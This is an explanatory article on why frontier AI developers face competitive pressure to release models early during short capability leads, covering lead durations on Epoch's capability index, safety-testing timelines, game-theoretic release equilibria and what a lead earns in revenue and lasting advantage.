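# Competitive Incentives to Deploy Frontier AI During Temporary Leads

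## What is a temporary lead in frontier AI?

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and they often overtake one another. A company has a temporary lead when its best model is better than any competitor's and it expects a competitor to catch up soon. It must then choose between selling the model immediately and holding it back for more testing and stronger safeguards. Each week it waits leaves less time to sell the model before a competitor catches up, so competition gives it a reason to release early.

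Suppose a developer has finished a model better than any on sale and expects its nearest competitor to release an equally good one in seven weeks. The developer's safety staff want two more weeks of testing. Releasing today would let it sell the best model on the market for seven weeks, while waiting would reduce that to five. The testing would therefore shorten its lead on the market by 29 percent, whatever that time turns out to be worth, but would improve its chance of finding a dangerous fault before the public does.

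### Frontier, lead, window, release

The frontier is the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, together with the few developers able to build them. A model can drop out of it within months as better ones appear. California's legislators needed a fixed threshold, so in SB 53, a 2025 law that the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A model that meets this definition still counts as a frontier model after better ones surpass it, which is why they also told a state agency to reconsider the definition every year.

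A capability lead is how far one developer's best model is ahead of its nearest rival's, measured in weeks or months. The window is the period during which a released model is better than anything rivals offer. The two can differ, though people often treat them as the same. A company that never sells its best model has a lead but no window. A short lead can also come with a long window. If a rival will finish an equally good model tomorrow but then needs seven weeks to prepare it for sale, the leader's lead is one day, but its window is about seven weeks if it releases now. The leader can only guess the length of the window, because it doesn't know when the rival will release its model.

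Release means making a model available outside the company, to everyone or to chosen customers. Giving testers access does not count as release, and SB 53 has the same exception. Most developers release through an online service that they can change or switch off. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and developers cannot recall those copies.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, limited the term to systems available only to the developer's own organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, rejected that limit because it excludes models that do safety-critical work inside a company and are also sold outside it.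 Staff often use a different version from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists differences such as weaker safeguards, "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and permission to run code or start training runs.

So the leader's two weeks of testing would delay release but not necessarily internal use. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use can already pose unacceptable risks. Even storing a powerful model's parameters can pose such risks, because someone may steal them.

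### What people mean by "ahead"

Calling a company "ahead" may mean that it sells the best model, that it has the best unreleased model, or that it has the strongest business. Outsiders can check only the first, by buying access to released models and testing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari, et al., 2026) describes companies using their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. The best released model is therefore probably not the best model in existence most of the time, and the company selling it may not have the best unreleased one.

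The gap between companies' internal and public models could widen. Delaney and colleagues think companies may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would also speed up competitors' research. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of systems internal, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. A company could then deliberately fall in the public rankings while increasing its actual lead.

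Business strength consists of customers, revenue, chips, data and ways of reaching buyers. California's SB 53 treats it separately from model quality. To count as a "large frontier developer" under the law, a company must have trained a frontier model, or begun to, and also have annual revenue above $500 million. A company has a lasting position if its business advantage survives after rivals match its model. The leader in the example is ahead on models but could be far behind on business. If so, it may see its seven-week lead as a rare chance to win customers, while a company that already has them would lose less by waiting.

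### From the end of training to general release

Training has no definite end. After the main training run, developers refine a model by alternating between further training and tests until they are satisfied with the results (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The later steps also overlap, but they usually begin with capability tests, followed by safeguards, outside testing, a limited preview and general release.

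Capability tests check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, the cheapest method is to compare the new model's scores with those of a model already judged safe. This is mostly automated and takes days. If a model comes near a worrying threshold, staff need to test it more closely on the particular skills that experts think novices lack and need in order to succeed. These tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if they turn something up. In the most realistic trials, novices attempt a simulated version of the whole task with and without the model's help. These trials are so expensive that running them for every model may not be feasible.

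Being ahead makes safety testing slower. A developer can quickly clear a new model by comparing it with one already judged safe, provided the new model is weaker, or about as strong with similar safeguards. The leader's new model is stronger than anything on sale, so this comparison will often not clear it. Seven weeks later, the rival may be able to make this comparison with the leader's model. The leader can automate more of the tests and start some during training, but trials with human participants are much harder to speed up.

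Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Many developers have made what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which require a developer to add a given protection if tests show a given dangerous ability. Read strictly, these commitments make developers wait for test results before adding safeguards. A developer can avoid this delay by building protections in advance for the worst result it thinks plausible, though it may build some it turns out not to need.

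Outside testers repeat and extend the company's own checks. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it uses them because independent organisations bring additional perspectives and methods. This step is the easiest to shorten, because a developer need only hand the model over late, and the easiest to shorten badly. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is four of the leader's seven weeks, and twice what its safety staff are asking for. In the United States, the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners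 get it. A leader that allowed the full 30 days before selling to anyone would have less than three weeks left.

In a limited preview, the developer gives the model only to chosen customers. The benefit is clearest in computer security, where a general release would give attackers and defenders the model on the same day. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes a preview in which defenders use the new model to find and repair weaknesses while attackers still have only the previous generation. In that paper's model, the rate at which repairs spread across users' machines does not depend on how capable the AI is, so a shorter preview protects fewer machines. The leader's window with the preview customers opens on the day the preview starts, which partly makes up for the delay in general release.

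General release takes hardly any time, and some safety work can follow it. A developer that controls access can monitor how people use the model, tighten its filters or withdraw it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these measures help with harms that build up gradually but do little about a sudden, severe one.

Developers can run many of these steps side by side, so the whole process takes less calendar time than the steps would take one after another. The process can also take longer than expected. If a tester finds a serious fault in the leader's second week, engineers will have to change the model and some of the tests will have to start again.

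### What safety work competes with

Safety investment is the time, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to testing, safeguards and research that make a model less likely to cause harm. Economists often measure its benefit as a reduction in the hazard, the chance per unit of time (such as a month) that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet.

Computing power is the easiest part to quantify. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's chips among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research, and a chip used for one is unavailable for the others at that time. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool". Gan's illustrative starting point allocates 45 percent to customers, 50 percent to research on stronger models and 5 percent to safety research.

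If the leader doubles the safety share of its computing power to 10 percent, the extra 5 points could come from customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers would cut customers' computing power by a ninth. Taking them from capability research would slow it to √(45/50), or about 95 percent, of its old speed, because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the number of chips. Over seven weeks, that would delay the next model by two or three days. On these assumptions, reallocating the chips sets the leader back less than holding back the finished model, which takes two weeks from its window.

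It is harder to count the staff that safety work takes away from building models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers have separate teams for testing and building models, so testing need not pull engineers off the next model. Fixing the problems that testers find often does, since it can require more training. Some safety work takes no resources from capabilities work, or saves as much as it uses. Testing early can reduce the total amount of testing, and some safety research also makes models more capable. The debate between racing (advancing capabilities at full speed) and pacing (holding progress to a rate that safety work can match) is about the remaining safety work, which does compete with capabilities work.

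### Games and equilibria

How long a lead lasts depends partly on the rival, who may be watching the leader. Game theory studies such situations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes in its definition that the outcome may be one that no player intended.

A game-theory model is a simplified description of the players, the choices open to each, what each knows, and the payoff each receives from every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

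Give the rival a choice too. Its seven weeks include two weeks of safety testing, which it could drop in order to arrive in week five. The leader's window then has these possible lengths:

| | Rival keeps its tests | Rival drops its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leader releases now | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Leader tests for two more weeks | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |

Suppose the leader wants a long window between its release and the rival's, and the rival wants a short one. Each values its own two weeks of testing as much as one week of window, because tests prevent lawsuits and embarrassment. Whatever the rival does, the leader gains two weeks of window by releasing now and loses tests worth one. The rival likewise does better by skipping its tests, which shortens the window by two weeks. The only equilibrium is for both to skip testing. The window then lasts five weeks, the same as if both had tested,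 so each company has given up its tests for nothing. Neither can fix this alone, since a leader that resumes testing while the rival does not is left with three weeks.

Both companies would be better off here under a common rule, meaning a limit or safety requirement that binds every competitor. But if each company valued its tests as much as three weeks of the window, both would test without a rule. These payoffs include harm to the public only to the extent that the companies expect to pay for it.

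Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would to keep a rival from acting first. The leader in this example is not preempting, because it has seven weeks and would still be first after its tests. It would have reason to preempt if it suspected that the rival's model was finished but not yet released.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) present a more detailed model in *AI Safety and Competition*, in which two firms each choose whether to deploy now or test first and decide later. Each firm's technology may be unsafe, and tests catch an unsafe one only some of the time. A firm may pay for only part of the damage it causes. If the first firm to deploy has safe technology, it keeps more than half the market when the other follows. This is a first-mover advantage, a gain that an equally good later entrant does not get. Choi and colleagues compare the equilibrium with what would maximise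 the firms' joint profit, and then with what would be best for society. Calling a release "too early" requires a benchmark of this kind. Release is too early by the firms' own standard when both would be better off if both tested, as in the table. It can also suit both firms and still be too early for the people who would bear the damage.

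## How long do capability leads last?

The leader in the example expected a lead of seven weeks, which is about as long as real leads have lasted. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ranked the models released since 2023 and found that, from February 2024 on, new best models kept their place for a median of about seven weeks. But OpenAI's GPT-4 led for almost a year, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November 2026 that OpenAI matched eight days later. Companies also tend to stay ahead longer than any one of their models, because the company in the lead often releases the next best model too.

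### How Epoch compares models

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. One benchmark isn't enough, because models soon get nearly everything on it right, and developers don't all report the same ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI describes a version that uses 41 benchmarks, and the version behind the seven-week figure uses more than 50.

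Overlaps between benchmarks make this possible. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken tests B and C, their results on B link all three tests. Epoch's researchers introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, though Epoch controls the index. They estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, with the kind of formula that educational testers use for exams. In its basic form it is:

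expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 0.2, a model 5 points above the difficulty should score 73 percent, a gain of 23 percentage points. But a model 20 points above should score 98.2 percent and one 25 points above 99.3 percent, so the same 5-point difference in ability barely changes the score. Epoch AI notes beside its fitted curves that scores on benchmarks with steep curves approach the maximum especially fast, so it has to keep adding harder benchmarks.

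The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the results alone can't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. Epoch set both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) documents in its audit of academic AI evaluation. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

A similar formula fitted only to *Messier* (2026), a separate collection of benchmark results, ranked 74 models in an order close to Epoch's, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean the same order). This is good evidence that the index sorts stronger models from weaker ones across several years of releases, but much weaker evidence of which of two models a point apart is ahead.

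### Turning points into months

The top score has risen in close to a straight line, even though Epoch AI's formula doesn't use dates. Epoch AI put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. One point therefore represents about 26 days of progress at the newer pace and two months at the older one.

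Epoch scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in its November 11, 2026 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, against 169 for the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At a rate of 14 points a year, the 5-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. The jump was large by past standards. Epoch's trend line, extended from its September data, reaches only 168 that week, and the upper end of the 90 percent range for the next record is about 174.

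Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed the two models roughly tied at the top of the index, so Fable 5.2's lead, equal to four months of progress at the trend rate, lasted eight days.

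The arithmetic is right, but it answers a different question. Four months is how long the frontier as a whole has usually taken to rise by 5 points. OpenAI did not start from 169 on the day Fable 5.2 came out, since it must already have had a better model nearly finished. Earlier records, taken from Epoch's scores and dates, fit the conversion just as loosely:

| New record | Points above the old record | Weeks of trend | Weeks it led | Who ended the lead |
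|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 | 25 | 14 | OpenAI itself |
| o1, December 2024 | 6.0 | 22 | 14 | Google |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 0.3 | 1 | 6 | Google |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.8 | 10 | 3 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 5 | 19 | 1 | OpenAI (tie) |

The big jumps by o1-mini and o1 produced the longest leads since GPT-4, though both leads ended far sooner than the conversion from points to time implies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made a bigger jump than GPT-5 Pro and led for half as long. The conversion has to work on average, because Epoch fits its line to these same records. But a leader deciding whether it has time for two more weeks of testing needs information about one particular rival, which the points don't provide.

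### Leading models and leading companies

GPT-4 took the lead on March 14, 2023 and held it for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Of the 17 models that Epoch counted after GPT-4, o1 held the lead longest, at 98 days.

These are the leads of models. When OpenAI replaced o1-mini with o1, one model's lead ended and the company's did not. Joining consecutive records by the same company in Epoch's September data gives a different picture:

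| Company at the top | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | February 29, 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | April 9, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | June 20, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 200 |
| Google | March 31, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 216 |
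| Google | November 18, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | June 9, 2026 | 180 |

After GPT-4's year-long lead, the median company lead is 78 days. But OpenAI led for 596 of the 635 days between September 2024 and June 2026, in stretches of six or seven months. Google interrupted it twice, for a few weeks.

When a company is choosing between releasing a model and testing it further, the company's overall lead often matters more than the lead of any one model. OpenAI released o1 on December 17, 2024, while o1-mini was still ahead of every rival. No rival beat o1-mini until the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. If rivals had kept to the same dates, OpenAI could have held o1 back for nearly five more weeks without losing first place, though its margin over competitors would have been smaller.

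Many of these changes of leader were by tiny margins. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in the lead by scoring 0.3 points higher, when the error range on each score was at least 6 points wide. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Scores also shift when Epoch adds results and recalculates. In June 2026 ProPakistani (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. Epoch's own analysis of leads through that month put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.8. In the data Epoch published for a comparison in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks from February 19, 2026, which would break OpenAI's last 180-day run. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 soon after its launch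 and 169 by November, a difference equal to eleven weeks of progress at the trend rate. Seven weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the name at the top of the list changes, but clear superiority changes hands less often.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Developers further from the frontier tend to trail it by months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

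The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in just 5 percent of them. Requiring the open-weight model's central score to be higher raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year. A change from three months to four is small compared with these differences, so it is weak evidence that open-weight developers are falling further behind. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers can't tune for, and because closed developers don't always release their best models.

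The strongest open-weight models come mostly from China, so the open-weight and Chinese lags overlap, though some Chinese developers also sell closed models. For Chinese models in general, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead at about seven months. Epoch's September data show a smaller lead in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3 on its release on July 16, a little over four months after an American model first passed that score on March 5. When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September with 166, the gap grew to nearly 9 points, or about seven months of progress at the trend rate. Seven months is the best single estimate, but the lead changes by several months as each side releases new models. Fable 5.2 will have widened it again unless a Chinese developer has since released something much stronger.

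### Why leads erode

Access to chips probably explains much of why American companies lead each other by weeks but lead Chinese developers by months. Transformer attributes the American lead over China to roughly ten times as much computing power, a result of Nvidia's dominance in AI chips and of American export controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The leading American companies face no such ban and can buy chips from the same suppliers and sometimes from each other. Meta agreed in early 2026 to rent Google's chips, according to *This Week*, a list of technology headlines. Chinese developers differ from American ones in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of chips.

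Methods also spread. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. DeepSeek and Google released theirs in the same week of January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February. Rivals often learn what to copy before they can use the model. On September 2, 2026, the day before he thought GPT-6 Astra might launch, the blogger Reece (2026), in *Astra*, discussed a press report on its design, which passes information through the same part of the network several times. Such a report helps engineers choose which idea to pursue, though it doesn't fully explain how to implement it.

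Some of the knowledge moves between companies when researchers change jobs. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* (Faster, Please!) mentions that Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, now works for Anthropic. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes heavy hiring by both companies. These are anecdotes, and neither writer estimates by how many weeks such hiring shortens a rival's lead.

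A rival can also put large numbers of questions to the leader's model and train its own on the answers, which researchers call distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic is an interested party, but it acted as if it believed the accusation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, the company gave Fable 5 filters for distillation and other risks, and requests that trigger them go to an older model. Outsiders can't distil a model until they have access to it, so longer private testing also delays distillation, which gives a leader a reason to wait.

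Leads shrink most abruptly when rivals already have finished models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 appeared. Nobody trains, tests and launches a frontier model that quickly, so OpenAI must have had most of Astra ready. In June 2026, just after Fable 5 came out, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve preview customers one by one. Anthropic could therefore learn from the press that a rival had a finished model waiting.

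A rival with a model ready doesn't always take the lead. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, its best version scored 161.1, still 1.4 points below Fable 5. Close releases also don't always mean that one company was waiting for the other. OpenAI alone set four records between December 2025 and April 2026, and at that rate some launches will fall close together by chance.

All of these causes would have less effect if AI began to speed up the leader's own research enough for it to outrun copying.

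### What the top score leaves out

Epoch scores models that outsiders can test, so its day counts strictly measure windows and can mislead about capability leads. Faster, Please! describes Fable 5 as a deliberately constrained version of Mythos, which Anthropic thought too capable at hacking for public release. Epoch's mid-2026 data list an early Mythos preview without an index score. Anthropic may therefore have had the better model for part of OpenAI's 180 days at the top and chosen not to sell it generally.

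A single scale also averages across tasks on which different models lead. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, Fable 5.1 still led on software engineering, 167 to 164. A customer who wanted a model to write code had no reason to think the lead had changed hands.

Some leads are much wider than 5 points. On RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Fable 5.2 by only 2.5 points, 53.9 percent to 51.4 percent. Other leads have grown too wide for the test to measure. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent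 on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Even a much better model could gain almost nothing on either test.

The leader can differ from one index to another. Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon on the combined score published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Epoch's index, it took first place from GPT-6 Astra. Google and OpenAI could therefore each have cited an independent ranking to claim the lead in early November.

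Leads and ties on the ECI do not reflect price. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI chose that comparison, and the two scores cover slightly different sets of tasks because the leaderboard left out nine on which Fable 5.2 had used a fallback model. Even so, a cost difference near that size would matter more to many buyers than a few points on the ECI. Buyers also have reason to discount small gaps at the top, because when Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

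## What does a lead earn, and which gains outlast it?

Even if buyers discount a gap of a few points, the loss from giving up two weeks of a lead depends on what the lead earns. Some of the earnings are a premium, meaning the extra sales and higher prices a developer gets only while its model is the best on sale. The rest are gains that last after a rival catches up, such as customers who stay or chips bought with the money. A company that expects only the premium can weigh two weeks of testing against two weeks of extra sales, but one that thinks it is building a lasting position has more at stake.

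### What two weeks of testing cost

In the running example, two weeks of testing take 29 percent of a seven-week window, but they would take only 4 percent of a window as long as GPT-4's year at the top. Both figures assume that the leader can't affect the rival's release date, and some rivals do keep to their own schedule. OpenAI evidently did when it matched Claude Fable 5.2 after eight days. If Anthropic had tested for two more weeks and OpenAI had kept to its date, Fable 5.2 would have come out six days after its rival and had no window.

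Other rivals start when the leader releases a model, because they learn from the release. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but releasing the model showed that reasoning worked at scale, and DeepSeek and others turned their efforts to reasoning.

Against a rival like that, testing delays the leader's window but doesn't shorten it. The leader's money arrives two weeks later, which costs a little interest, but the market may have grown by then. You and Bye (2026) found in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI roughly tripled its revenue in the year to August 2026. At that growth rate, the market would be about 4 percent bigger after two weeks.

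A rival can also have its own model on the way and be able to copy. The window then ends at whichever comes first:

| Rival's situation | Window if released now | Window after two weeks of tests | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model due in 7 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 weeks | 29% |
| Own model due in a year | 52 weeks | 50 weeks | 4% |
| Copies in 7 weeks, has nothing of its own | 7 weeks | 7 weeks | none |
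| Own model due in 30 weeks, or copies in 16 | 16 weeks | 16 weeks | none |

In the last row, the leader could test for up to 14 weeks without losing a day. But the leader doesn't know which row applies. The close American rivals of late 2026 seem to fit the first row, and developers further behind seem closer to the last two.

The percentages also assume that every week of the window earns the same amount. If sales of the new model instead build up steadily from zero, the last weeks are worth the most, and cutting seven weeks to five loses 49 percent of the premium. Some evidence suggests that existing customers switch to a new model faster than that. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced a breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models by Ramp, a company whose payment cards about 70,000 businesses use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and it accounted for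 3.5 percent of July's spending, which implies an average of about 14 percent over its eight days on sale. Winning customers from another company probably takes longer.

Lasting gains can greatly raise the cost of testing or leave it unchanged, depending on how the leader earns them. Say the leader's premium is $100 million a week, and each week at the top also wins customers who will bring in another $200 million after the lead ends. Two weeks of testing then cost $600 million, compared with $200 million if the leader lost only the premium. But if the lasting gain goes to whoever releases first, by any margin, the leader keeps all of it, because it would still be first by five weeks. People who say that a short lead forces an early release usually assume that gains build up week by week.

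### Whether a model earns back its cost

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated whether GPT-5 paid for itself before OpenAI replaced it. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so they counted everything the company sold in those four months:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
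| Computing power to run the models | $4 billion |
| Gross profit (revenue minus that computing power) | $2 billion |
| Staff, marketing and administration | $1.7 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

OpenAI roughly broke even on running its models, before counting the fifth or so of its revenue that it paid Microsoft under a partnership deal. It did not come close to recovering the $5 billion, which would have taken ten months at a gross profit of half a billion dollars a month. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very fast.

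The development cost is the least certain estimate. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and there is no clear rule for assigning a share of it to GPT-5. Some of the $5 billion paid for work that went into later models, and some of the work behind GPT-5 was done earlier. The revenue figure overstates GPT-5's contribution because it includes sales of older models and subscriptions that people would have kept anyway. The premium GPT-5 earned by being better than its predecessors must have been much smaller than $2 billion.

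Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that models pay for themselves even though company accounts show losses. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes Amodei's example, in which each model earns twice what it cost to train. A company might spend $1 billion on a model, then earn $2 billion from it in the same year that it spends $5 billion on the next one. It would report a $3 billion loss that year even though every model it had finished made money. Dubach worries most that open-source competitors will shorten the period in which a model can command a high price.

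Profit margins have also risen since the GPT-5 estimate. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* reports that Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing power for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and had a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent in 2025. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of more than 70 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. If OpenAI had earned 70 percent on its $6 billion, it would have made $4.2 billion, still short of the $5 billion. But Anthropic's revenue has grown so much that the whole company was profitable for two quarters in a row, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). A short lifetime makes it hard for a model to pay for itself, but very fast sales growth can make up for that.

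OpenAI could still have been right to build GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a loss-making model attracts customers, helps a company raise money and gives its engineers knowledge they use in the next model. If OpenAI was counting on those benefits, the release date mattered mostly for its effect on lasting gains, which are also the hardest to measure.

### Being first and earning most

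OpenAI led Epoch's index for the six months to June 2026, but Anthropic overtook it in sales during that time. Anthropic more than tripled its annualised revenue in the first quarter (You and Bye) and took in over $11.5 billion in the second (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Bloomberg put OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, according to Park in the news site Forkast, while the industry publication The State of AI inferred $7 billion or $8 billion from other disclosures. On any of these figures, Anthropic sold at least 40 percent more than OpenAI, with roughly a twentieth of the users.

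The two companies sell to different customers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in December 2025, most of whom pay nothing. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and by March 2026 it was receiving most of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracks, as Axios reported in *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026). Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many different models, found that Anthropic received 65 percent of the spending but handled 30 percent of the tokens, the short pieces of text used to measure usage. Anthropic therefore earned more than four times as much per token as its competitors.

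So there is a premium for quality, but it doesn't follow the ranking closely. Claude Fable 5 had the top score in July 2026, but it received 8 percent of the spending in Ramp's breakdown, while Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 received 28 percent. Willison thinks Fable's cost explains this. Businesses that wanted programming help may also have preferred Anthropic's models throughout the six months when OpenAI ranked first.

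Google's gains from a lead are harder to measure, because it has led only briefly and it sells AI inside its search, cloud and office products, which makes the AI revenue hard to separate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) leaves Gemini out of its revenue totals. Google can tolerate being second for a few weeks, because people will still be using its products when it catches up.

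### Gains that might stay

The simplest way to keep customers is to make switching hard. Switching is easy for a program that sends requests to a model over the internet. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, estimates that it takes two lines of code, because nearly every supplier accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Replacing a personal agent that has learned someone's habits is harder. Choi and colleagues note that the user loses that personalisation, has to spend time training a replacement, and disrupts other software connected to the agent. These agents are spreading, so switching is probably getting harder on average.

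Even high switching costs would only help a company keep the customers it already has. If spending on AI triples in a year, two thirds of next year's spending is new, and competitors can still win it. Anthropic could therefore pass OpenAI without taking many of its customers, and OpenAI's own revenue tripled over the same period. In a seven-week window, a company wins a small part of a market that will soon be much larger.

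User data could be a stronger advantage, since they might improve the next model as well as keep customers. Users' questions, corrections and complaints show developers where a model fails, especially on unusual requests that nobody would think to test. A better model attracts more users, who supply more data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop using the ratio of how much user data improve a model to how fast the data lose their value. Several firms can compete until this ratio exceeds a critical threshold, when the market tips towards a single firm. The paper argues that AI is crossing that threshold, because developers now rely more on human feedback and model-generated data, and less on public text that anyone can collect.

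The record since 2024 doesn't fit a market that has tipped. Three companies have kept replacing each other at the top, and Anthropic got there with a twentieth of OpenAI's users. Perhaps its users' data are worth more, since programming tasks usually end with code that either works or doesn't, a clearer result than a casual chat gives. Even then, a developer would have little reason to hurry, because the loop depends on how many suitable users it has over years, and a seven-week lead adds only the users it wouldn't otherwise have had.

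In AI, distribution, meaning the ways a company reaches buyers, has produced one large lasting advantage. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and kept its hundreds of millions of users while the lead in model quality passed repeatedly between companies. Some of that reach carries over to business customers. According to Axios, 28 percent of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went through personal plans. OpenAI spends heavily to keep that reach. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that serving free users cost it around $4 billion in 2025, nearly half of what it spent on running its models. They think advertising could bring in between $2 billion and $15 billion a year.

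ChatGPT gained its large user base by being the first product of its kind, not by having the best model for seven weeks. No company has repeated that with a better model alone. A company that has never led can also have wide distribution. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Arbel and Tokson describe how OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Google still had its search users, and could offer them Gemini when it was ready.

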